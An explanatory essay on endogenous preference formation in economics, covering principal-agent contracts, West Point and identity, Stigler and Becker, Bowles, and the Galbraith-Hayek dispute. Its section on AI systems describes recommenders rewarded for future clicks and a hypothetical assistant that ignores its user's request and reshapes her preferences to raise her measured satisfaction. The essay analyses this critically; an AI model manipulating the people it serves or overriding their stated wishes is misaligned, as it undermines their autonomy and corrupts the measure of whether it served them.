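# Endogenous preference formation: when an outside party shapes what an agent values

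## What is the difference between changing incentives and changing preferences?

Endogenous preferences are preferences that depend on something inside the situation under study, such as a school, a market, an employer or another person's deliberate effort. Most economic models instead assume fixed, or exogenous, preferences, which means they take what each person wants as given and unchanged by anything that happens in the model. The choice between the two assumptions matters most when one party has a stake in what another does. If preferences are fixed, an employer or advertiser can change only what people get for an action or what they know about it, but if preferences are endogenous, they can also try to change what people want.

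*Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton 2005) takes its leading example from West Point, which trains officers for the United States Army. On the first day, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off and put on a uniform. They then report to an older cadet in a red sash with a salute and a set sentence, which they repeat until they get both exactly right. The older cadet reprimands them for every small mistake. Four years of training follow. Akerlof and Kranton interpret all this as a way to change the cadets' preferences until they match the Army's goals. A graduate who falls short of the ideal of an officer feels bad about it. Economists would say he loses utility, a numerical measure that is higher for outcomes a person prefers.

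The West Point example does not depend on what the Army pays. It adds to the standard model of motivation, which typically starts with a person who already has preferences over, say, apples and oranges. In an interview published by the Stone Center (2025), Kranton recalled that she and Akerlof began by talking about what they thought was missing from economists' models of choice.

### The basic principal-agent model

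The principal is the party that wants something done and sets the terms. The agent does it and has preferences of its own. The principal cannot see how hard the agent tries, only the results, which depend partly on luck. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell whether the owner of a stolen car left the door unlocked or was unlucky enough to attract an expert thief.

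In *Contract Theory*, Gabriel Carroll (2021) describes a principal who offers an agent a contract that states a payment for each possible result. The agent either accepts it or takes the next best option. An agent who accepts then chooses an action, which the principal does not observe, and the principal pays the amount promised for the result. A workable contract must meet two conditions. The agent must prefer the action the principal wants to the alternatives (the incentive constraint), and must do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it (the participation constraint).

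Suppose a worker can work hard or coast. The firm has a good day with probability 0.8 if the worker works hard and 0.4 if the worker coasts. Hard work is unpleasant enough that the worker would need an extra 10 dollars a day to make up for it. Another employer offers a job worth 50 dollars a day. If the firm pays a base wage of 40 dollars and a bonus of 25 after a good day, hard work brings 40 + 0.8 × 25 = 60 dollars on average, worth 50 after subtracting 10 for the unpleasantness. Coasting brings 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 50 dollars on average. Both constraints barely hold. With a smaller bonus, the worker would rather coast, even if the firm raised the base wage enough to keep the worker from leaving. With the same bonus and a smaller base wage, the worker would take the other job.

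If the worker did not mind risk and could bear any loss, the firm would lose nothing by being unable to see the worker's effort. Carroll shows that the firm could in effect sell itself to the worker, who would pay a fixed sum, keep whatever the work produced, and so have every reason to work well. But most workers dislike a wage that varies for reasons outside their control, so the firm has to pay more on average to get them to accept it, and few could pay a large sum after a bad year. Paying by results is therefore an expensive way to get effort that the firm cannot see, which gives it a reason to look for other ways.

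### Payoffs, beliefs and preferences

Under the incentive constraint in the example, the amount by which effort raises the chance of a good day, times the bonus, must be at least as large as the unpleasantness of the effort. In numbers, (0.8 − 0.4) × 25 = 10. An outside party who wants more effort from this worker can change any of these quantities, as long as the base wage is high enough for the worker to stay.

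Raising the bonus changes the payoffs. The probabilities are a matter of belief, because the worker acts on their own estimate of the chance of a good day. Someone who learns that coasting succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, not 40, will work hard for a bonus of 20. A firm can reduce the 10 dollars of unpleasantness by buying better tools, but this again changes only the payoffs, because the job itself has become easier. If the same work with the same tools comes to feel less of a burden, say because the worker now takes pride in it, the worker's preferences have changed. West Point tries to change this felt burden. If it fell from 10 dollars to 4, a bonus of 10 would be enough.

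Economists who study influence usually treat the agent's preferences as fixed. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, writes that standard theory offers a principal two ways to motivate a reluctant agent, to pay or to persuade, and he works out how best to combine them over time. His running example is Uber, which varies both what drivers earn and how much they can see about a trip before they accept it. He finds that there is always an optimal contract in which the principal pays only after committing to withhold no more information. In his model, neither payment nor persuasion changes how much the agent values each action in each circumstance.

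The word "preferences" can refer to preferences over actions or over outcomes. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists incentives, technology and information as the broad ways to influence behaviour, and describes incentives as a change in "(induced) preferences over actions". A bonus changes preferences in that sense, since the worker now prefers effort to coasting. But the worker still ranks outcomes as before, preferring more money to less and less tiredness to more. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that applied economists normally mean preferences over outcomes, while decision theorists often mean preferences over actions. Here the word means preferences over outcomes, and they change only when a person ranks the same outcomes differently while holding the same beliefs.

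A woman who smoked a pack a day might quit because her payoffs, her beliefs or her preferences changed. Her payoffs changed if the government doubled the tobacco tax and she now finds a pack too expensive, though she enjoys cigarettes as much as ever and thinks them just as dangerous. Her beliefs changed if the price stayed the same but a doctor showed her a scan that raised her estimate of her own chance of lung disease. She always cared more about her lungs than about smoking, but she had misjudged the risk. Her preferences changed if she stopped wanting to smoke even though the price and the risk stayed the same. The taste might now disgust her, or she might have come to think of herself as a nonsmoker who would be ashamed to light a cigarette.

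The difference between these explanations shows when someone undoes the cause. If the government repeals the tax, the woman who stopped smoking because of the price starts again. The woman who stopped because of the scan starts again if the clinic discovers that it belonged to another patient. The woman who no longer wants to smoke does not start again in either case.

### Why behaviour alone often cannot settle it

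Until somebody undoes the cause, an observer who counts cigarettes sees the same thing in each case. Manski gives a precise version of the problem with the ultimatum game, a laboratory game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have read this as a taste for fairness. Manski imagines proposers who either want only their own money or care equally about both players' payoffs, and who differ in how likely they think it is that the other player will accept. For a sum of 12 dollars, his formulas give these offers:

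| What the proposer expects | Proposer wants only their own money | Proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from one half to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

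Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four are purely selfish. An experimenter who sees only the offers cannot tell the fair proposers from those who fear rejection. Manski proposes asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities instead of guessing what they believe.

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, proposes a different check: an institution has changed preferences, and not merely behaviour, only if the new preferences explain what people do in situations other than the one in which they acquired them. He defines preferences broadly, as whatever accounts for a person's actions in a given situation apart from beliefs and capacities, so values, habits and addictions all count. For example, a soldier who obeys only within sight of the sergeant has responded to an incentive, while one who keeps the same standards after leaving the Army has probably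 acquired new preferences.

That check separates preferences from payoffs well, since a person who moves away leaves the old payoffs behind. It is worse at separating preferences from beliefs, because people keep their beliefs when they move. The woman who stopped smoking because of the scan will also refuse a cigarette abroad, where tobacco is cheap. To show that her preferences changed, a researcher would need to use both methods, observing her where tobacco is cheap and asking how likely she thinks she is to get lung disease. Even then, she may only have become better at resisting a craving that is as strong as before, which in Bowles's terms is a change of capacity.

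The line between belief and preference is not always sharp. Bowles remarks that his pleasure in ice cream may depend on his belief that it does not make him fat. The same difficulty arises in advertising. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow 2009), a survey of field evidence, describes an experiment in which Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters that a South African lender sent to its customers. Adding a picture of an attractive woman increased the take-up of loans about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The picture contained no facts about the loan, but it may have worked without changing anyone's ranking of outcomes, either by drawing attention to the offer or because customers took it as a sign of what sort of lender this was. DellaVigna and Gentzkow call such effects "preference-based" persuasion and admit that they are stretching the term. Their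 category includes any message that works other than through beliefs, even if it does not lastingly change what someone wants.

They still insist on the distinction because judging whether persuasion benefits people depends on it. In a simple model where people reason well from what they hear, access to more information cannot leave them worse off, since they can ignore it. A message that works through emotion or changes preferences may leave them worse off. The woman who stopped smoking because of the scan can say that she now serves her old aims better. If her aims have changed, someone has to decide whether to judge the change by her old aims or her new ones.

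### Deliberate shaping and side effects

West Point deliberately tries to change its cadets, but much of what shapes preferences has no such purpose. Bowles allows for both when he writes of "deliberate (as well as unwitting)" modification. He expects it most in long relationships that a contract cannot fully specify. For example, an employer who cannot write "work conscientiously" into an enforceable contract has a reason to care about an employee's work ethic. The employer also has years of daily contact in which to affect it, whether or not anyone plans to.

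Besides the drill, Akerlof and Kranton describe how soldiers also change as "a byproduct of normal operations", through separation from civilian life and constant contact within the unit. They draw on *The American Soldier*, a study of combat troops in the Second World War. A recruit at first behaved bravely to escape the other men's ridicule, which is a non-monetary incentive. In time he internalised the standard and felt worse when he fell short of it, regardless of who was watching. So an incentive can turn into a preference without anyone intending it. The same may happen to the woman who stopped smoking because of the tax. If her craving has gone after a year without cigarettes, the tax has changed what she wants, even if the finance ministry wanted only revenue.

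### AI systems as agents and as outside parties

Some AI systems can also change preferences without anyone intending it. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error to raise a score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score, and developers often intend it to represent a person's preferences. A recommender system, which picks the next video or article for a user, might score a point for each click. The policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, in this case which item to show which user. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts. With a horizon of one step, the best policy shows whatever the user is most likely to click now. With a long horizon, showing items that make the user more likely to click next month also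 increases the reward.

In principal-agent terms, an AI system trained on a reward function is an agent whose preferences someone else has chosen. The developer writes the reward function, and training instills the preferences, well or badly. The developer doesn't have to design a wage around existing preferences, as a firm does with its worker, or use a hazing ritual to change them.

The system can also change what the people it serves want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health brought more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables.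 The best policy by that measure is therefore to ignore her first request and support the unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but the assistant acting as her agent is also the outside party that changed her preferences.

Their mathematics does not distinguish between the ways this might happen. It represents Alice at each moment by a "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else that affects how she judges what the assistant does. In this framework, the assistant would change her reward function whether it gave her sound evidence that her diet was harmless or wore down her concern for her health. Treating these cases alike may do no harm when predicting what a trained system will do, but it matters when judging the result, for the same reason it mattered with the woman who stopped smoking.

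Alice's case also reverses the roles at West Point, where the principal shapes the agent. The Army changes its cadets while its own goals stay the same, so it can still judge whether the training made good officers. Alice is the principal, and her assistant, the agent, has changed the goals it was supposed to serve. Her satisfaction at the end therefore no longer shows whether the assistant served her well.

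## Why did economists treat preferences as fixed, and what does that miss?

Suppose beef sales fall by a tenth in a year. An economist who allows tastes to change can say that people now like beef less. The same economist could have explained a rise just as easily, so the explanation doesn't help predict next year's sales. An economist who assumes tastes are fixed must look for another cause, such as cheaper chicken or lower incomes, and can check whether chicken prices or incomes fell.

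Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, built the best-known defence of fixed preferences on this worry. The title is a Latin saying, "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that an argument should stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker propose instead that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same to everybody. The basic principal-agent model makes a much weaker assumption. It allows agents to have different tastes, as long as nothing in the model changes those tastes.

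Stigler and Becker ask economists to assume stable tastes because the assumption yields more useful explanations, not because they have proved it. They admit that anyone could name a dozen puzzles they cannot solve. But they call changing tastes a "convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has bogged down. They argue that an economist who settles for "tastes changed" leaves the problem to psychologists or anthropologists, while assuming stable tastes forces the economist to keep looking for hidden differences in prices and incomes.

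### How a listener can change while her utility function stays the same

Their leading example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change in preferences with a utility function that stays fixed. They argue that people want music appreciation, which they produce by spending time listening. They write the listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. M depends on the time she spends and on her skill as a listener, which they call "consumption capital". This skill depends on her education and grows as she appreciates more music.

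In a simple version, appreciation equals skill multiplied by hours. A beginner has a skill of 1, so an hour gives her one unit of appreciation. After a year of listening her skill is 2 and an hour gives her two units. If her time is worth 20 dollars an hour, a unit of appreciation costs her 20 dollars at first and 10 dollars later. Stigler and Becker call this a shadow price, since she bears the cost though nobody charges it. She consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of anything when it becomes cheaper. (The early price is really somewhat below 20 dollars, because an hour of listening now also makes her a better listener later.)

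This account has consequences that an economist can check. Suppose the listener starts with three hours a week, which give her three units. If she wants five units once the price has halved, she needs only two and a half hours, less than before. If she wants eight, she needs four hours. Her listening time therefore grows only if halving the price more than doubles the number of units she wants.

Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose makes later doses less effective. Suppose a user starts with four doses a week and gets four units of euphoria. Once tolerance has halved the effect of a dose, each unit costs him twice as much, so he settles for three, but he now needs six doses to get them. His heroin use rises only if his demand for euphoria responds weakly to its price, so Stigler and Becker expect a tax on a harmfully addictive good to take money from addicts without reducing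 their use much. Just saying that heroin changes tastes would not lead to that prediction.

Stigler and Becker explain other apparent changes of taste in the same way. Old people may keep to old customs because they have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones. People who follow fashion may have a constant desire for social distinction, which they lose when others buy newer clothes. Advertising, in their account, changes what people know or think they know. Suppose a woman wants prestige and believes a 100-dollar necklace will bring her one unit of it. If a campaign convinces her that the necklace brings two units, the price of a unit falls to 50 dollars and she may buy more jewellery, though she values prestige no more than before. Stigler and Becker allow that the campaign may be false, so advertising could leave the woman worse off even if they are right that it doesn't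 change her tastes.

### What Bowles says the assumption leaves out

Bowles thinks economists who take preferences as given treat people much as Thomas Hobbes did when he asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to each other. He thinks this assumption limits what economists can explain, because institutions influence values, tastes and personalities, and also leads them to misjudge policies that affect what people want.

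Suppose pride in the job keeps the felt burden of hard work at 4 dollars a day for the worker in the bonus example. A firm that takes this number as fixed will offer a bonus of 10 dollars. But if the bonus makes the worker see the job as a mere exchange of effort for money, the burden may go back up to 10 dollars. The worker then coasts, and the firm needs a bonus of 25 dollars. The firm's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that its policy would not change the worker's preferences.

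Bowles proposes five channels through which markets and other economic institutions affect preferences:

- **Framing.** People may choose differently from the same options when the choice looks like a market exchange.
- **Motivation.** Pay and other outside rewards can alter how much people like an activity for its own sake.
- **Norms.** Institutions affect which standards of conduct spread. A reputation for generosity, for instance, is worth more to someone who will meet the same people again.
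- **Tasks.** People carry attitudes that they learned at work into the rest of their lives.
- **Cultural transmission.** Institutions affect how parents bring up children and who else teaches them.

Framing is the weakest of these channels by Bowles's own standard, which requires new preferences to carry over to other situations. He suggests that market settings may only bring out selfish responses that people already had, and he knows of no evidence that a frame's effect lasts once the frame is gone. The other channels fit his standard better, but he concedes that few of the five have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

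His model of cultural transmission answers the complaint that changing tastes can explain anything. In it, people copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. Let p be the share of people who have trait x, with everybody else having trait y. The share stops changing when

ασ(p − k) = (1 − α)(b_y − b_x).

Here b_x and b_y are the payoffs to the two traits, α is the weight people give to conformity rather than payoffs, σ is the strength of the pull towards the common trait, and k is the share of people with trait x at which conformity favours neither trait. If α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, then 80 per cent of people can keep trait x even though trait y's payoff is 0.3 higher, because both sides of the equation equal 0.15. If young people then start leaving the village for work and α falls to 0.25, x starts to decline, because at the same payoffs the pull of conformity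 is 0.075 and the pull of the better payoff is 0.225. The model gives a reason for the change in preferences, and evidence that x spread after such a fall in α would count against it.

Bowles grants that the fixed-preference assumption has merits. It gives economists a common framework and discourages them from explaining every surprise as a change in tastes. It also guards against governments that would like to redesign people's minds, and against utopians who avoid questions of scarcity by supposing that people could learn to want less. His only objection is that the assumption is unrealistic. He points out that Becker himself complained in a 1995 magazine column that the American welfare system "corrupts the values transmitted to children", which is hard to reconcile with the view that tastes are fixed.

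Treating preferences as fixed also hides a reason for the public to care how people acquire them. An honest person benefits everyone who deals with her, but those people do not pay whoever made her honest. Her parents and employers may therefore put less effort into making her honest than would be best for everybody. Bowles regards this as a kind of market failure, which economists cannot detect in a model that takes honesty as given.

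### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that producers create

Both sides of an older dispute about advertising agreed that society shapes most of what people want. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that rich countries overrate the production of goods. The usual case for producing more is that it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith replied that if producers create those wants, production only fills a gap it made.

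Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or chamber pots. If the demons came on their own, it would make sense to find him the goods he wanted. But if he had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might do better to have fewer demons. Production can also create wants, either passively, as when people see a neighbour's new car, or actively, through advertising. Galbraith concludes that economists cannot assume people are better off when output is higher.

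Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts that most wants come from outside the person. He suggests that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are probably innate. But he denies that this makes the other wants less important. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek did not develop his taste for Jane Austen on his own. Schools set out to give pupils such tastes. If an outside origin made wants unimportant, nearly everything people call culture would be unimportant too.

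The example of literature refutes Galbraith's claim that wants must be "original with" a person to be urgent, but a weaker claim survives. When a firm creates a want and then satisfies it, the sale alone does not show that the customer is better off than she would have been with neither the want nor the product. A reader of Austen may well be better off, but to show that, one has to say what the novels do for her beyond satisfying her desire to read them.

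Galbraith also argues that a want cannot be very urgent if advertisers can create it, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This does not follow when the advertisement changes a belief. A campaign for smoke alarms might create all the demand for them, but people already wanted to survive a fire.

Hayek's other objection is that no single producer controls what consumers want. He argues that every producer tries to influence them, but how far each succeeds depends on what the others do and on the example of the consumer's friends and neighbours. Bowles cites research that supports him, in which personal contact did more than advertising to make people change brands. Hayek adds that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could determine what consumers want.

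Hayek's essay does not completely refute Galbraith's system, although DiLorenzo (2025), in *Hayek for the 21st Century*, an anthology from the free-market Mises Institute, calls it a "complete demolition." Galbraith was writing about production as a whole, and rival soap makers may cancel out each other's efforts to promote their brands while all of them encourage people to buy soap. Hayek's argument also depends on competition, so it does not cover an outside party that has little competition for influence over someone, as with the Army and its cadets at West Point. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises Galbraith's worry about AI systems that become good at satisfying wants they helped to create.

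### Can a larger utility function absorb every change?

Economists who want to keep preferences fixed can reply to all these cases that people's choices have changed but their fundamental preferences have not. Dietrich and List (2011), who offer a model of preference change, observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change.

The technical device is a state variable, a quantity that records the person's condition at a given time. The music lover's skill is one example, and Becker later developed the idea in *Accounting for Tastes* under the name "personal capital". Suppose a person ranks options by one utility function, u₁, this year and by a different one, u₂, next year. Let the state s be 1 this year and 2 next year, and define a function U(x, s) that equals u₁(x) when s is 1 and u₂(x) when s is 2. U stays the same however much the person changes.

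Economists can redescribe any change of taste as a change of state, so the redescription is not a discovery about people. It helps with prediction only if the economist can say more about the state. In the music example, skill grows with past listening and education, both of which an observer can measure. Saying only that some unobserved state has shifted explains no more than saying "tastes changed". Stigler and Becker's objection therefore applies to any change without a stated cause, whether the economist calls it a change of taste or a change of state. A model of changing preferences that states a cause, such as Bowles's, can meet their objection equally well.

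*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three models of what changes when people's preferences change. In the first, people only gain new information. In the second, their prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can their fundamental desires. An economist who uses only the first model has to attribute every new choice to new information.

None of this says whether a change was good for the person. Take Ann, who likes to spend her evenings at cards and dislikes concerts. Her parents send her on a music course, and afterwards she prefers concerts to cards. Here are two larger utility functions that both fit what she does:

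| | Cards | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Function A, before the course | 6 | 3 |
| Function A, after the course | 4 | 7 |
| Function B, before the course | 6 | 3 |
| Function B, after the course | 1 | 4 |

Function B is function A with 3 subtracted from both numbers after the course. On either function, Ann plays cards before the course and goes to concerts after it. But the course benefits her on function A, where she goes from 6 to 7, and harms her on function B, where she goes from 6 to 4. Watching how she spends her evenings can't show which function is right, because her choice depends only on which option has the higher number at the time. An economist could raise or lower both numbers after the course by any equal amount without changing the predictions.

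If Ann had chosen the course herself, knowing what it would do to her, her choice would be some evidence for function A, but it would show only how she judged the matter beforehand. Her parents chose for her, so we lack even that evidence. Before the course she would have called a life of concerts a waste of evenings, and she now thinks the same of cards. A larger utility function can contain both judgements, but whoever writes it has to decide how to compare them and cannot infer this from her behaviour.

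The music example avoids this difficulty because Stigler and Becker assume that the listener values appreciation in the same way throughout and only gets better at producing it, so her earlier and later evaluations agree. Their heroin example is harder. They conclude that a user who correctly foresaw the effects has more utility than if someone had prevented him from using it. This follows if the young user and the later addict share one utility function, but not if the addict's wants conflict with his earlier ones, and the same record of doses would fit either case.

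Economists cannot avoid the problem by leaving tastes out of the judgement. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985) explains that welfare economics needs tastes because an acceptable arrangement has to compromise between people whose preferences conflict. A policy that changes preferences can create such a conflict within one person's life, as between what Ann wanted before the course and what she wants now.

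### Changing preferences and planning to change them

Arguments about fixed preferences often conflate three claims: that preferences change, that outside parties can change them, and that they can do so predictably enough to plan on it. A woman who loved loud parties at twenty and can't stand them at fifty may show that preferences change, though perhaps nobody changed hers. To show that an outside party caused the change, a researcher has to compare her with similar people whom that party did not try to influence. Anyone planning on such a change also needs to forecast roughly how large it will be and what it will cost.

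Bowles compares acquiring preferences to acquiring an accent. A child who moves to a new town picks up the local accent from other children. The other children don't intend this, and the child's parents may be unable to prevent it. Evidence of this sort supports the claim that outsiders change preferences, but it doesn't show that any of them could produce a particular preference on purpose. Bowles writes that researchers know "surprisingly little" about how people come to have the preferences they do.

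However, a firm can plan with less control than Hayek had in mind when he denied that a particular producer can determine the wants of particular consumers. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and reaches 10 million people, 2 per cent of whom come to want the product and bring the firm $10 of profit each. The firm earns $2 million from them, twice what it spent, without knowing in advance which people it will win over. Nor does it need to know whether it changed their tastes or only their beliefs. In Stigler and Becker's model, where tastes never change, firms still choose their advertising budgets by comparing the cost with the extra revenue they expect. But the firm does need a reliable average over many people, which a parent hoping to pass on a love of music to an only child does not have.

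## When does it pay to change what an agent wants?

A firm that could reliably change its workers' preferences would still have to decide whether doing so was cheaper than paying them to work hard. Akerlof and Kranton developed their account of West Point into a model of that choice for a firm that cares only about profit. Kotsidis's *Call to Action* (2018) instead models a principal who wants the agent to do well, such as a doctor who hopes a patient will quit smoking.

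### What insiders and outsiders cost to employ

Akerlof and Kranton start from the basic principal-agent model, with high or low effort and high or low revenue. They add that the worker may think of herself as an insider, who identifies with the firm, or as an outsider, who does not. An insider believes she ought to work hard, and an outsider believes she ought to do as little as possible. The worker's utility is

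U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c|e*(c) − e|.

Here y is her income, e is her effort and c is her category, insider or outsider. I_c is the utility she gets from belonging to that category, e*(c) is the category's norm for effort, and t_c is the weight she gives to the norm. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so she loses utility if her effort is either above or below the norm. She dislikes variable pay because ln y rises more slowly as income grows.

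In this made-up example, low effort is 0 and high effort is 0.5. Revenue is high with probability 0.8 if the worker chooses high effort and 0.3 if she chooses low effort. The weight t_c is 0.5, belonging brings no utility in itself (I_c = 0), and another job would give her a utility of 0. The firm pays a wage w_H after high revenue and w_L after low revenue.

An insider who works hard meets her norm and gets 0.8 ln w_H + 0.2 ln w_L − 0.5. If she coasts, she saves the effort but falls 0.5 short of her norm, which costs her 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She then gets 0.3 ln w_H + 0.7 ln w_L − 0.25. She prefers to work hard if

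0.5(ln w_H − ln w_L) ≥ 0.25.

The incentive constraint requires a high wage about 1.65 times the low wage. The participation constraint, that working hard must give the agent a utility of at least 0, sets the level of the two wages. The cheapest contract therefore has ln w_L = 0.1 and ln w_H = 0.6.

An outsider who works hard bears the 0.5 of effort and loses another 0.25 for exceeding her norm, while coasting costs her nothing. The right-hand side of the incentive constraint is therefore 0.75 for her. For a worker with no identity, who has t_c = 0, it is 0.5. The cheapest contracts that get each of them to work hard are:

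| Worker | Low wage | High wage | Ratio of high to low | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.11 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 1.68 |
| No identity | 0.74 | 2.01 | 2.72 | 1.76 |
| Outsider | 0.64 | 2.86 | 4.48 | 2.41 |

Turning an outsider into an insider is therefore worth up to about 0.73 per period. It is worth less if the firm would not otherwise have paid the outsider to work hard. She would coast for a fixed wage of 1. Getting her to work hard costs the firm another 1.41 and raises the chance of high revenue by 0.5, so it pays only if high revenue exceeds low revenue by at least 2.83. If the difference is 2, the firm would have let the outsider coast, and turning her into an insider is worth only 0.32.

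### Where the saving comes from

Akerlof and Kranton describe two ways a firm saves money when a worker is an insider, meaning she identifies with the firm. She accepts lower pay overall, and her pay needs to vary less, so the firm does not have to compensate her for as much risk.

To separate the two in the illustration, suppose the firm could see effort and pay a fixed wage for it. It would pay an insider 1.65 and an outsider 2.12. The difference of 0.47 compensates the outsider for acting against her norm. The remaining 0.27 of the saving comes from the smaller risk. A worker with no identity would also accept a fixed wage of 1.65, so the 0.08 saved by turning her into an insider comes entirely from risk. With these numbers, the firm gains much more from ending an outsider's hostility than from making a neutral worker loyal. This would change if workers enjoyed belonging. If being an insider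 brought a utility of 0.1 in itself, both of the insider's wages would fall by about a tenth, and her expected wage would be 1.52.

The saving is larger when results are a weaker guide to effort. If coasting succeeds 50 per cent of the time instead of 30, the firm has to pay much more after high revenue to make effort worthwhile, and the value of turning an outsider into an insider rises from 0.73 to 1.12. Akerlof and Kranton also expect firms to invest more in identity when it is cheap to instil, when workers strongly dislike risk, and when output depends on high effort, especially at peak times. How long workers stay also matters, since a programme that costs 2 per worker and saves 0.73 a period takes three periods to pay for itself. Berdud García-López, Cabasés Hita and Nieto Vázquez (2012) model the choice over time for public organisations that can change workers' identity through the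 contracts they offer.

The armed forces meet most of these conditions. Many recruits are open to military values when they join, they live apart from civilians, and they find it hard to leave. Effort is hardest to observe in battle, when it matters most. Akerlof and Kranton therefore predict that armies will rely more on identity than on pay, and they note that American officers' pay long depended almost entirely on rank and seniority. In a 1955 comparison, civilian executives of seemingly similar rank earned five times as much as Air Force brigadier generals, although they supervised 60 per cent fewer people. The economists Asch and Warner offer another possible explanation for the small differences in pay between ranks. Armed forces cannot hire senior officers from outside, so they have to attract future generals with good pay at the bottom.

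A firm can also turn workers into outsiders without meaning to. In a later model by Akerlof and Kranton (2008), this happens when a supervisor reports on them. Without such a supervisor, workers identify with their work group, whose norm is less effort than the firm would like but more than an outsider would give. If they weigh that norm heavily enough (t_c of at least 1), they keep to it for a fixed wage, because they would lose at least as much utility by falling short as they would gain by saving effort. The firm may then do better without a supervisor, particularly one who would rarely catch anyone.

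Resentment can be expensive, as the earlier illustration shows. Suppose a supervisor sees everything, so the firm can pay a fixed wage, but his presence turns a worker with no identity into an outsider. The firm then pays her 2.12, compared with an expected 1.76 without a supervisor.

Akerlof and Kranton find a real case in the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's study of a wallboard plant near the Great Lakes. When the easygoing manager died, his successor enforced the rules, and the workers became hostile. But he also stopped them from signing in early to collect overtime and ended other perks. The workers may have been angry about these losses without seeing themselves or the firm much differently.

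### When pay rises along with motivation

In the illustration, identity replaces pay, because an insider does the same work for a smaller bonus. Akerlof and Kranton warn that this need not hold when there are more than two levels of effort. Because identity makes effort less of a burden, the firm may want more effort and pay extra to get it.

Suppose a third level of effort, 1, raises the chance of high revenue to 0.95, and the insider's norm is now this level. High revenue exceeds low revenue by 8, and the other numbers stay the same. The firm would ask a worker with no identity for effort of 0.5, as before, and pay her 2.72 times as much after high revenue as after low. It would ask the insider for effort of 1, which requires paying her 5.29 times as much after high revenue as after low. The insider's expected wage is higher, at 2.83 instead of 1.76, but the firm's expected profit from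 her is slightly higher too. Identity and pay are now complements, meaning the firm uses more of both together.

Akerlof and Kranton suggest that workers' commitment to the company made incentives work better at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer famous for paying by the piece. About half of workers' pay was a bonus based on managers' judgement, and the workers seemed unusually committed. Observers put the company's productivity at about three times that of comparable plants. This fits that explanation, but we cannot tell from one successful firm how much of the productivity came from commitment and how much from the piece rates.

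The insider in these examples never falls short of her norm. Miettinen (2007), in *Moral Hazard and Clear Conscience*, argues that Akerlof and Kranton therefore miss a cost. In his model, the contract specifies a target for effort, and a worker who misses it feels guilty. The firm sets the target above the effort it expects, because motivating her with some guilt costs less than exposing her to more risk. It must then compensate her for the guilt, or she will not take the job.

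In his simplest example, if the parameters for the cost of effort and the cost of risk both equal 1, a worker who feels no guilt gets a bonus of half what she produces, and her effort is 0.5. If her proneness to guilt is also 1, the firm sets a target of 1 and cuts her bonus to a third, and her effort rises to about 0.67. The firm's profit, before subtracting what she could earn elsewhere, rises from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the firm has to pay her for feeling guilty. So Miettinen's cost reduces the gain from instilling a norm but does not remove it.

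Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025), in *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, show that how a firm motivates workers affects their pay. They compare "guilt", which makes it more painful to fall short of a standard, with "inspiration", which makes effort less burdensome. In their model, the worker's effort is the probability that she succeeds, and the firm pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure. Effort e gives her a disutility of e²/2, and guilt adds ψ(e_c − e)²/2, where e_c is the standard and ψ is the strength of the guilt.

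Suppose the standard is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.4. Without guilt, her effort is 0.4 and her utility is 0.08. With guilt of strength 1, her effort rises to 0.6 but her utility falls to 0.04. If another employer offers her a job worth 0.08, the firm must raise the bonus to about 0.46 to keep her, so guilt and pay rise together. If the firm instead inspires her so that any given effort lowers her utility by half as much, a bonus of 0.28 is enough to keep her at 0.08 and her effort is 0.57, so inspiration replaces some of the pay.

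A worker with no good alternative is in a weaker position. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the firm and the worker would accept any job that gave her utility of at least 0.02. Without guilt, the firm's most profitable bonus is 0.4. If the firm creates guilt of strength 0.25, the best bonus is 0.3. Her effort is 0.4 in both cases, so the guilt only lets the firm pay less for the same work, and her utility falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

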